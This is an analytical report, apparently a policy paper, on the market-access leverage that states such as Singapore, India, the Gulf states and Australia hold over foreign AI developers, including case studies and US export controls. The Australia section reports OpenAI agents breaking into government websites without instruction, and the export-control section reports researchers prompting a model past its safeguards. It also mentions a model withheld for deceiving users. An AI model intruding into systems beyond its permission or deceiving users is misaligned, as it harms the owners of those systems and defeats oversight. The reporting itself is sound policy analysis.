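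Anthropic already accepts larger revenue losses for commercial reasons. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each, so one such customer probably matters more to the company than all of Singapore.

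#### Singapore

Singapore's own demand is worth between $200 million and $800 million a year on these estimates. Anthropic's large customers spend an average of $2.2 million a year, so about 90 such customers would be enough to reach the lower figure. DBS Bank and Grab are already customers, and many multinationals have their Asian headquarters in the city.

Regional headquarters make Singapore's AI market look bigger than it is. A company that buys AI there for its offices across Asia could sign the contract in another country if Singapore restricted a model, and the developer would keep the sale.

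Enforcement is also uncertain. Singapore's government can enforce a rule, but the country's economy is built on finance and technology and would suffer quickly without the best models. Its officials are therefore likely to ask for things that developers can provide with little effort. The language tests are one example, and Anthropic has worked on some with Singapore institutions since 2023.

#### India

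India's importance depends on how many of its users pay, and how much. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra. Suppose a tenth of them live in India and 3 percent of those pay $5 a month. OpenAI would earn $180 million a year from 3 million subscribers. If it could charge $20 a month, the American price of Anthropic's basic paid plan, and keep the same subscribers, it would earn $720 million. The figures for India are invented, but they show how a market with a huge number of users can still produce modest revenue.

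In the short run, the other 97 million people in this example might cost OpenAI money, because each question uses computing capacity. In that case, the capacity freed by leaving India would be worth more than the lost profit. But OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions, which gives it a way to earn money from people who will never pay much.

Business customers could be more valuable. India has a large software industry, and coding tools have been among the fastest-growing AI products. Some of this revenue may not be recorded as Indian, since an American bank with engineers in Bengaluru may pay for their tools from New York. A restriction that covered those engineers would put more revenue at risk than India's sales figures show. It would also draw complaints from foreign employers, which India wants to keep.

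#### The Gulf

The Gulf figures cover six governments with separate laws, so no single government can withdraw the whole market. The United Arab Emirates produces about a quarter of the region's output. Under the example's assumptions, a developer would expect to lose between $8 million and $34 million a year by refusing a demand from the Emirates alone.

Governments and the companies they control account for much of the Gulf's spending on AI, so a restriction is easy to impose and a few decisions could move a large part of the market. But the Emirates badly want American models and investment, and a developer that knows this will put p well below 0.5. At a p of 0.2, the expected loss would fall to between $3 million and $14 million, which would justify paying for language tests but not always for a filter. The Gulf market would look much larger to a developer if its governments made the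 same demand together.

### Growth prospects

Yearly revenue can understate what a developer would give up by leaving a market, because customers' spending can grow quickly. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. According to Sacra, customers that Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. A bank that pays $200,000 this year may become a very large account.

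The worked example had an expected loss of $50 million a year. At a 15 percent discount rate, five years of those losses would have a present value of about $193 million if the market stayed the same size, and about $1.0 billion if it doubled every year.

That total assumes a restriction, once imposed, would last all five years. If the government had a 30 percent chance of lifting it each year, the total would fall to about $385 million. That would still be enough to pay for a substantial one-off change, such as building better safety training data for several Indian languages.

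Growth helps India most, because many of its potential customers spend little or nothing on AI today. Singapore is already a heavy user and has less room to grow. A state also has to make its demands at the right time. As banks and ministries build more of their work on a model, the developer has more revenue to lose, but the government would also suffer more from carrying out a threat.

Competition adds to the pressure on developers to accept a state's terms. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release changes which is better. If one developer left India and the other stayed, Indian programmers would get used to the remaining product, and the first might struggle to win them back. Competition helps the state only if at least one good supplier accepts its terms.

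### Whether developers can split compliance by market

All these calculations depend on the state wanting something that a developer cannot cheaply confine to one country. Schwab and colleagues describe the dispute between Christoph and Iradukunda over how often that is true.

L is close to zero if Christoph is right that a developer can vary the documents between markets and keep the same model. But if Iradukunda is right that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, L is very high, because a company that followed the code only in Europe would need a separate model there.

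Anthropic's products suggest that the answer lies between the two. According to Sacra, Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 from the same underlying model with different safeguards, and offers Mythos only through programmes for trusted users. It divides its customers by trust, not by country, but it could use similar methods to give Indian accounts a stricter filter. This counts against Iradukunda's argument, at least for safeguards that surround the model.

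Other measures are difficult to limit to one market. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon gives the same result in every country. Protecting the model's parameters from theft also benefits every market, because a copy stolen in one country can run anywhere. Extra safety training is harder to classify, because a developer could train a separate version for one market. It would then have to test and update that version with every release, which few markets of this size would justify.

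Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, but even there he thinks European requirements could shape developers' practice only if the EU specified them early enough. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's point about early forking. Once a model is finished, a filter is the cheapest fix for almost any fault, and the developer can apply it in just one country.

Singapore normally gets new Anthropic models only when customers do, which makes it hard to influence how they are trained. It would have a better chance of influencing the next model if it published its tests before training finished. For example, it could publish a set of Malay and Tamil safety questions, with a pass mark that government buyers will apply to all future models. Developers would then have time to fix failures during training, whereas they would probably respond to a complaint after release by adding a filter.

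States can also unintentionally make it easier for developers to create a separate version for their market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China would struggle to spread its rules through products, because companies often already made separate versions for the Chinese market. Anthropic is working to run its models on servers in Singapore, according to Young and Yeo. That could protect Singaporean data, but it might also make it easier for the company to apply some settings only there.

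Christoph seems to be right about most current demands in these three markets, which are largely for documents, labels and tests of finished applications. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for rarer demands, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. A state that wants a model-wide change has to demand something that only such a change can provide, and A is then at its highest.

### Investment as a source of influence

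Gulf and Singaporean funds also own part of the industry. The Singapore state investors GIC and Temasek took part in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead it. The Qatar Investment Authority joined an earlier round in 2025, according to Sacra, which names no Indian state investors.

An investor has influence mainly when a company needs its money, and Anthropic has plenty. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz points out that this is nearly all the money it had ever raised. A Gulf fund that refused to invest more unless Anthropic met a safety demand would probably have little influence.

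Outside shareholders will not have much formal power either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders after the listing. A separate trust, set up to balance Anthropic's public mission against its commercial goals, will generally elect a majority of the board. The founders' company could defeat a safety proposal even if GIC or MGX voted all its shares for it.

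The funds could still ask questions in private, such as why a company tests its models less in some languages. A large investor can get a meeting with senior executives that a small country's regulator might not. But if a safety measure cost Anthropic $100 million, a fund that owned shares would bear part of that cost, while much of the benefit would go to people who own none.

Sovereign funds could gain influence over Anthropic if it needs to raise money again. It has $69.8 billion of computing commitments due in the twelve months from September 30, according to Sacra, against $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Operations also brought in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company can pay for now, but if growth slowed, its later commitments could force it to seek new investors. A sovereign fund could then set conditions before investing, when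 it would have much more influence than an existing shareholder.

### Data centres as a source of influence

A state that hosts data centres can also influence developers through its control of permits, electricity and land. If a developer with revenue of $68 billion and a 50 percent margin lost a Gulf data centre that provided 3 percent of its computing capacity, and could not replace it, it would lose about $1 billion a year in profit. If it instead lost all its Gulf customers, who provide 1.1 percent of its revenue, it would lose about $150 million after reselling the freed capacity.

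When computing capacity is scarce, a state therefore has less influence as a customer and more as a host of data centres. When capacity is plentiful, the developer could easily replace the data centre but not the customers. A Gulf state that had both would keep some influence in either case. Singapore has little spare land or energy for large data centres, so its influence depends much more on its customers.

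Almazora reports that Anthropic warns investors its business could suffer if outside suppliers limit its access to computing or raise the price. But the six partners behind the $518 billion of commitments, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are all American companies. They may put some of the machines abroad, but a government that wanted to press Anthropic through a local data centre might have to start with a partner such as Amazon, which could have its own agreement with the state about power and taxes.

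Governments also weaken their position when they pay for data centres themselves. If an Emirati fund owns the data centre, cutting off the developer leaves the fund with expensive machines until it finds another tenant. The threat is more believable before construction, when the developer still needs permission and the state has not yet spent the money. At that stage, a government could ask, as part of the agreement to build, for its testers to have early access to new models or for notice of serious incidents.

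## What happened when governments restricted foreign technology services

The estimates for Singapore, India and the Gulf depend on guesses about how a developer would react to losing a market. Since 2023, several governments have blocked a foreign AI service or threatened to, and others have done the same with phones and social networks. Most of the companies made concessions within about four months, usually documents, deletions or settings for local users.

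The last three rows of the table are non-AI cases, included to help show whether AI companies behave unusually. Each time runs from the demand or restriction to the settlement, except in the Australian row, where it runs from the prime minister's disclosure to OpenAI's apology.

| Case | Demand | Sanction | Time | What changed | Level and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Explain and justify the use of personal data, check ages | Order to stop processing Italians' data | About 4 weeks | Privacy notices, age check, training opt-out | Documentation, plus a variant for EU users |
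| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | Legal grounds for sending data abroad, deletion of prompts | No new app downloads | 72 days | Korean privacy policy, choice over data transfers | Documentation and local variant |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Grok, 2026 | Stop sexualised images | Access blocked | 22 days in Indonesia | Written promises, limits on images | Local variant, plus a global limit with several possible causes |
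| India and Grok, 2026 | Remove images, review safeguards | Threat to X's protection from liability | 9 days | Posts and accounts removed | No confirmed change to the model |
| India and untested models, 2024 | Government permission before release | Unclear | 14 days | India dropped the demand | None |
| Australia and OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Explanation, faster warning | Public criticism, parliamentary inquiry | 5 days | Apology, promise of faster warning | Global procedure |
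| Brazil and X, 2024 | Block accounts, name a legal representative | Service suspended | 39 days | X complied and paid fines | Local |
| Indonesia and the iPhone 16, 2024–25 | Local production or investment | Sales ban | About 4 months | Apple promised investment | None to the phone |
| Canada and Meta, 2023 | Pay news publishers | Legal duty to bargain | No settlement | Meta removed news | Local withdrawal |

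### Privacy orders in Italy and South Korea

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated a possible breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would defer to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy (The Decoder, 2023). On April 12 the regulator published its terms, which gave OpenAI until April 30 to tell people how it used their data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training on users' data (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023).

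ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, added a way to request deletion of inaccurate information, and given all European users a form to keep their chats out of its training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It had also added an age check at sign-up. The Garante let the service resume but still wanted a proper age-verification system and a publicity campaign, The Hill's *OpenAI* reports.

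When a European fills in the opt-out form, OpenAI leaves that person's chats out of the training data for future models, which people everywhere use. But losing some conversations would hardly change what those models can do. The form also covered all of Europe, where the same data-protection law applies and other regulators could have issued similar orders. A country of Italy's size outside the EU would not have had the support of a shared law and other regulators.

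In the same week, OpenAI let users worldwide turn off their chat history, which kept those chats out of training. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ban prompted this change, which would make it a small Brussels effect. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said the feature came from months of earlier work and not from the ban. But a company has reason to say this even when it is untrue, because admitting that a ban worked would encourage more bans.

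South Korea's privacy regulator put milder pressure on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company's apps disappeared from Korean app stores on February 15, 2025, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). The suspension applied only to new downloads, and the regulator advised existing users not to enter personal information, The Asia Business Daily reported. Koreans could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

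In April the regulator told DeepSeek to secure legal grounds for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. By then the company had added age verification and fixed several security weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Downloads resumed on April 28 with a privacy policy in Korean, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Users could now opt out of having their data sent to certain companies in China and the United States.

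The Korean regulator said that DeepSeek was free to return once it had at least partly followed the recommendations, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. Italy also settled for partial compliance. OpenAI responded faster than DeepSeek, perhaps because it had lost its whole Italian service, while DeepSeek had lost only new users in Korea. However, DeepSeek also had to wait for the regulator to finish its inspection. Neither regulator tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

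### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. On January 2, India's information technology ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back. It warned that X could lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

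X got a short extension, but the ministry found its first reply inadequate. By January 11, according to Indian officials, X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. X responded quickly, but most of what it did dealt with pictures Grok had already made. The demand for a review of Grok's safeguards could have led to a deeper change, but no public evidence shows that it did.

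Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines joined them within a week. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw a pattern of Southeast Asian states becoming early movers on AI safety.

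Indonesia restored access to Grok after X sent a written commitment to improve the service and prevent misuse. Its communications ministry said it would keep checking the safeguards and could reimpose the ban, according to Marketing-Interactive. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by late January, but an AFP report carried in SpaceDaily's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) dates the Indonesian decision to February 1. The AFP date is more reliable because the report quotes the official who announced the decision that day.

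xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and completely exclude pornographic content, especially child sexual abuse material, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. Since retraining would have affected every country, a promise to one market suggests that xAI planned to filter prompts and pictures there and leave the model as it was.

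X also announced on January 14 that, for all users worldwide, Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It said it would block the generation of such images only where they are illegal, which shows how easily the company could divide its compliance by market. Neither limit required retraining the model. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok in tests published in early February.

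Southeast Asian governments cannot take sole credit for the global limit. Britain's media regulator, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, had opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on the day of X's announcement. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably added to the pressure, and they continued until X made further promises, but the two investigations gave the developer good reason to act even without the blocks.

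### India's advisory on untested models

India had made a more ambitious demand two years earlier. On March 1, 2024, its information technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. The ministry was reacting partly to an answer by Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

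If India had enforced this requirement, it could have delayed a frontier model's release in one of the world's largest markets. But the advisory did not say what tests a model had to pass, who would assess it or how long approval would take. Startups and investors objected strongly. On March 4 a minister said the requirement was meant for large platforms, not startups, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that did not require permission. Platforms still had to warn users that such models might be unreliable, which a developer can do with a line of text.

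Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections during those two weeks. It applied the restriction in other countries too, including the United States, and had announced plans for it in December 2023. India's complaint may have made the company more cautious, but it cannot have prompted the policy.

The advisory failed so quickly that it is weak evidence of how much leverage India gets from controlling access to its market. The ministry gave way before any developer had to choose between submitting a model and leaving. The weakness was domestic, because requiring permission for foreign models would also have delayed the Indian companies that build on them. A government with a published test and a legal basis for requiring it might have held out longer.

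### Brazil, Indonesia and Canada against other technology companies

Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X on August 30, 2024, after the company refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office, leaving no legal representative in the country whom the court could hold responsible. The court also froze the local accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, and threatened to fine people who reached X through software that hides their location. X eventually blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about 5 million US dollars) in fines. The service resumed on October 8.

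This case shows that a determined state outside the United States can make a defiant American company comply, though it may need drastic measures to do so. Few regulators of banks or hospitals could cut off a whole service, and fewer could freeze a related company's money. Even then, X only had to obey orders about accounts and people in Brazil, and its product stayed the same elsewhere.

Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 in October 2024 because Apple had not met a local content rule, which companies can satisfy through local production or investment. Apple agreed in February 2025 to invest in manufacturing and training, and the phone went on sale in April. The ban won Indonesia money and jobs, but a company can provide these without redesigning anything, so the ban is poor evidence that Indonesia could make a developer alter a model.

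A 2023 Canadian law requires large platforms to pay publishers for the news they carry. Rather than pay, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada starting August 1 that year, and news was still missing there two years later. Google had threatened to remove news too but agreed in November 2023 to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

The two companies faced the same law in the same market, so market size cannot explain the difference. News matters more to a search engine than to a social network, and Meta could keep nearly all of its Canadian business without news. Meta also had reason to fear that other governments would copy the law. This is the cost of precedent in the earlier formula. A developer could similarly withhold only the feature a government objects to, such as image generation, and keep selling the rest.

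### AI products that reached the EU late

Developers have delayed launches even in the EU, which has about 450 million people and much stronger laws than any of the states above. In May 2023, Google's Bard chatbot was available in 180 countries and territories, but not in the EU. Google postponed a planned June launch there after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information. Google launched Bard in the EU on July 13 with clearer explanations and more controls for users.

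Apple released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but not on iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025. It blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law. Meta held back its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 after the Irish regulator asked it to stop using Europeans' posts for training, and launched a limited version there in March 2025.

Meta went further with its open-weight Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024. The licence for those that can process images gives no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU, although people there may use products that contain the models. EU deployers therefore had no lawful access to models that their competitors abroad could download for free.

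A late launch in one market is in effect a local variant, as in the earlier example of a one-week delay. Customers who have to wait may blame their own government, and Apple and Meta had reason to encourage that blame because both were lobbying against European rules. Some of the delay may also have had ordinary causes, such as adding languages.

Google's changes to Bard show that a regulator can win concessions by making a company wait, but the changes again concerned information and settings. If developers will withhold products from the EU for months over privacy and competition law, Singapore or the Emirates should expect at least the same treatment over a costly safety demand. Their banks and ministries would probably find a five-month delay harder to tolerate in 2026 than Europeans did in 2024, because much more work now depends on these models.

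### How much the confrontations can prove

The table includes only cases that became public, which could bias the picture in either direction. It would omit a developer that quietly gave a central bank the test results it wanted, and also a ministry that asked for the results, was refused and dropped the matter. Governments usually turn to a public ban after private requests have failed, so the table probably overrepresents uncooperative companies and confrontational regulators.

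Reports of the outcomes also come largely from people with an interest in declaring success. X wanted its service back, and officials wanted to end blocks that inconvenienced their own citizens. The Indonesian ministry promised to verify Grok's safeguards, but a written commitment alone does not show that the safeguards work. To test them, a government could run the same set of prompts before the block, after service resumed and some months later, and publish the failure rates. It would also have to run the prompts from an account abroad to learn whether the change was local.

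The preference for local changes may reflect what governments asked for. A privacy regulator wants notices and consent, and a communications ministry wants certain pictures blocked in its own country. Companies can do both without changing the model. Among the AI cases, only India tried to make testing a condition of release, in a 2024 advisory that it withdrew within two weeks. The record therefore contains almost no real attempts to obtain model-wide changes, and one abandoned attempt cannot show that such changes are impossible.

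### Australia and the breaches by OpenAI's agents

Australia's dispute with OpenAI is the only one in the table about a severe risk, because it involved AI agents breaking into computer systems without being told to. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records.

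OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data in at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed the responsible agency's inbox for public tips, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on September 23.

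Australia relied on public criticism, a parliamentary hearing and the prospect of new legislation rather than restricting ChatGPT. It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in to answer questions from a parliamentary committee.

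OpenAI had also changed how it trains and tests its models. It replaced agents' live internet access in the research environments concerned with saved copies of web pages, and added monitoring that would have alerted staff to the Australian activity. These model-wide changes address a severe risk. If Australia had caused them, this would be the clearest success by any state without a frontier developer.

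The sources disagree about why OpenAI strengthened its security. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) presents the change as an effort to win back Australian confidence. But *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the safeguards to an earlier incident, in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

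The order of events supports Smalley and Greig's account. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had already published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on July 24. That incident led OpenAI to review its agents' past activity, which is how it discovered the Medicare breach. Australia may have made the company finish the work sooner or explain it more fully, but the Hugging Face incident was the more likely cause.

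Neither Kwon's testimony nor Smalley and Greig's report attributes two other changes at OpenAI to Australia. Kwon told the committee that the share of computing power devoted to alignment, meaning work to make models do what people intend, had risen to a low double-digit percentage. On the same day as the apology, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users.

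Australia can more plausibly take credit for the change in how OpenAI warns the victims of its agents. Kwon said the company had learned to inform them early, even with partial information, and to use the right government channels. The change could also help organisations in other countries, since OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But it does not make another breach less likely.

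Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email. A government that cannot find such incidents itself and does not penalise hiding them therefore has a reason to offer the kind of leniency that India's guidelines propose.

Australia got its results through publicity and the threat of a law. None of the pressure went through local deployers or government purchasing, because the agent was working inside OpenAI and not for a customer. Other states can take the same approach, but it depends on an embarrassing event.

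On November 10, Albanese announced a regulator to enforce safety standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout a model's development and report incidents rapidly. They would also have to let Australia's AI safety institute independently check their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm.

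Such a law would make access to the Australian market depend on how a company develops and tests its models, something none of the governments in the table had managed. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, which would be a small burden for them. Independent checks could be a much larger one, and the government has not yet set the penalties for refusing them.

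## Export controls, trade rules and pressure from the developers' home governments

Australia's planned regulator could one day tell a frontier developer to accept independent checks or leave the market. The developer may not be free to choose, because its home government also cares who gets the model and on what terms. For the leading models outside China, that government is the United States. When a state negotiates with a foreign developer, the developer's home government can stop the sale, punish the buyer state or impose its own conditions.

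### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign national to access either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), called this the first time a government had blocked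 an AI model that customers were already using.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found the same vulnerabilities when it repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order did very little to reduce the capabilities available worldwide.

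The legal basis was also shaky. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends chip companies confidential letters about particular customers. This letter, however, covered every foreign national in the world.

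The government's best argument is probably that a user can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not enough. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

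One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The controls ended a week later. The legal case for the controls was weak, but this helped foreign governments little because Anthropic had complied on the day the letter arrived.

### How access returned, and on whose terms

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26 it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). These partners were American organisations, though their foreign employees could use the model too. On June 30 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

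*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises the terms for lifting the controls, as set out in a Commerce Department letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic says it also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

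Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company applied it to Fable 5 everywhere, so the negotiation in Washington also made the model stricter for programmers in places like Bengaluru and Singapore.

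Within 18 days, the US government had obtained a model-wide change and a promise of pre-release testing. No state without a frontier developer has obtained anything comparable by threatening to close its market. The US government has also influenced a release without issuing an order. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to.

Governments that depended on the models had no part in the settlement. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so giving the developer technical help did not protect a country from the cut-off. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used a G7 summit to call for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. India lost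 access along with everyone else, even though it was Anthropic's second-largest market at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

The order would have obstructed foreign regulators as well as customers, since a state can't make a developer hand over evidence that the developer's own government forbids it to share. Even if Anthropic had been willing to let officials at Singapore's AI institute test Fable 5, it would have needed a licence because they are foreign nationals.

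### Models that are not on general sale

Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of serious software flaws in April. About 200 institutions in 15 countries had access by June, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The Wire, an Indian news site, cites an early June report that India had joined the group.

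A government can threaten to refuse a product only if a developer is offering it. When a developer restricts access to a model, the government must apply for it on the developer's terms, and the developer loses little revenue if the government withdraws. Governments therefore have the least market-access leverage over the models that most worry safety researchers, at least until those models go on general sale.

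The US government now has a say in these decisions too. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations, it was still coordinating with the US government about extending access to its foreign partners. A ministry that wanted to use the model to defend its networks would then have had to satisfy both the company and the US government, and would have been in a poor position to add safety demands.

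### Licences for advanced chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, will require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to BIS, it published the rule on November 19, 2026. The rule takes effect 90 days later, in mid-February 2027.

The rules are aimed at China, whose companies cannot legally buy the best American chips but could rent computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia that had bought them. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across the region. There is no sign that Washington chose the five countries because of their AI safety rules.

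Even so, the rule affects those countries' bargaining power. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep importing chips into Singapore without licences, while a Singaporean operator has to apply. If Singapore told an American cloud company to meet a safety condition or leave, local operators might be unable to get the chips they would need to replace it.

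The rule also affects the alternative of running an open-weight model domestically, which requires the same kind of chips. A bank could run a smaller model on hardware it already owns, but serving millions of customers with a large Chinese model on a local company's machines might still depend on an American licence.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for the country's companies, which suggests the government is seeking an exemption. In its notice, the United States also warns of broader trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so Singapore has a strong reason to avoid unrelated disputes with Washington while it negotiates.

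In July, the United States moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of countries for export controls. BIS justified the move by citing the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). But access to AI chips is limited to approved entities, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Washington can presumably change the list of approved entities to reward or punish individual Emirati firms without renegotiating its wider relationship with the country.

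### How dependence reverses leverage

A threat to refuse a model works only if the developer believes it. For example, a state might value a safety condition at $40 million a year, while blocking the model would cost local firms $25 million. If officials also see a 5 percent chance that the American government would retaliate with measures costing $1 billion, that adds $50 million to the expected cost, for a total of $75 million. The developer can also calculate that blocking the model would cost the state more than the condition is worth, so it has little reason to believe the threat.

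The developer then lowers its estimate of the chance that the state will act. In the earlier example, if fear of Washington cut that chance from 50 to 10 percent, the most the developer would spend to avoid a ban would fall from $50 million to $10 million a year. That would still cover the language tests, but it would barely cover the local filter.

Dependence hurts a state most when its demands are expensive to meet or highly visible. The United States is unlikely to retaliate against a country whose central bank asks how often a chatbot leaks account details, but it might well retaliate if a foreign government tried to delay the release of an American model, particularly one with military uses.

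### Whether buyers can turn elsewhere

A cut-off also gives buyers a reason to leave. French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against having only one option. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School expects such controls to increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). If American companies and officials fear that allies will become less dependent, they should want to accommodate foreign customers.

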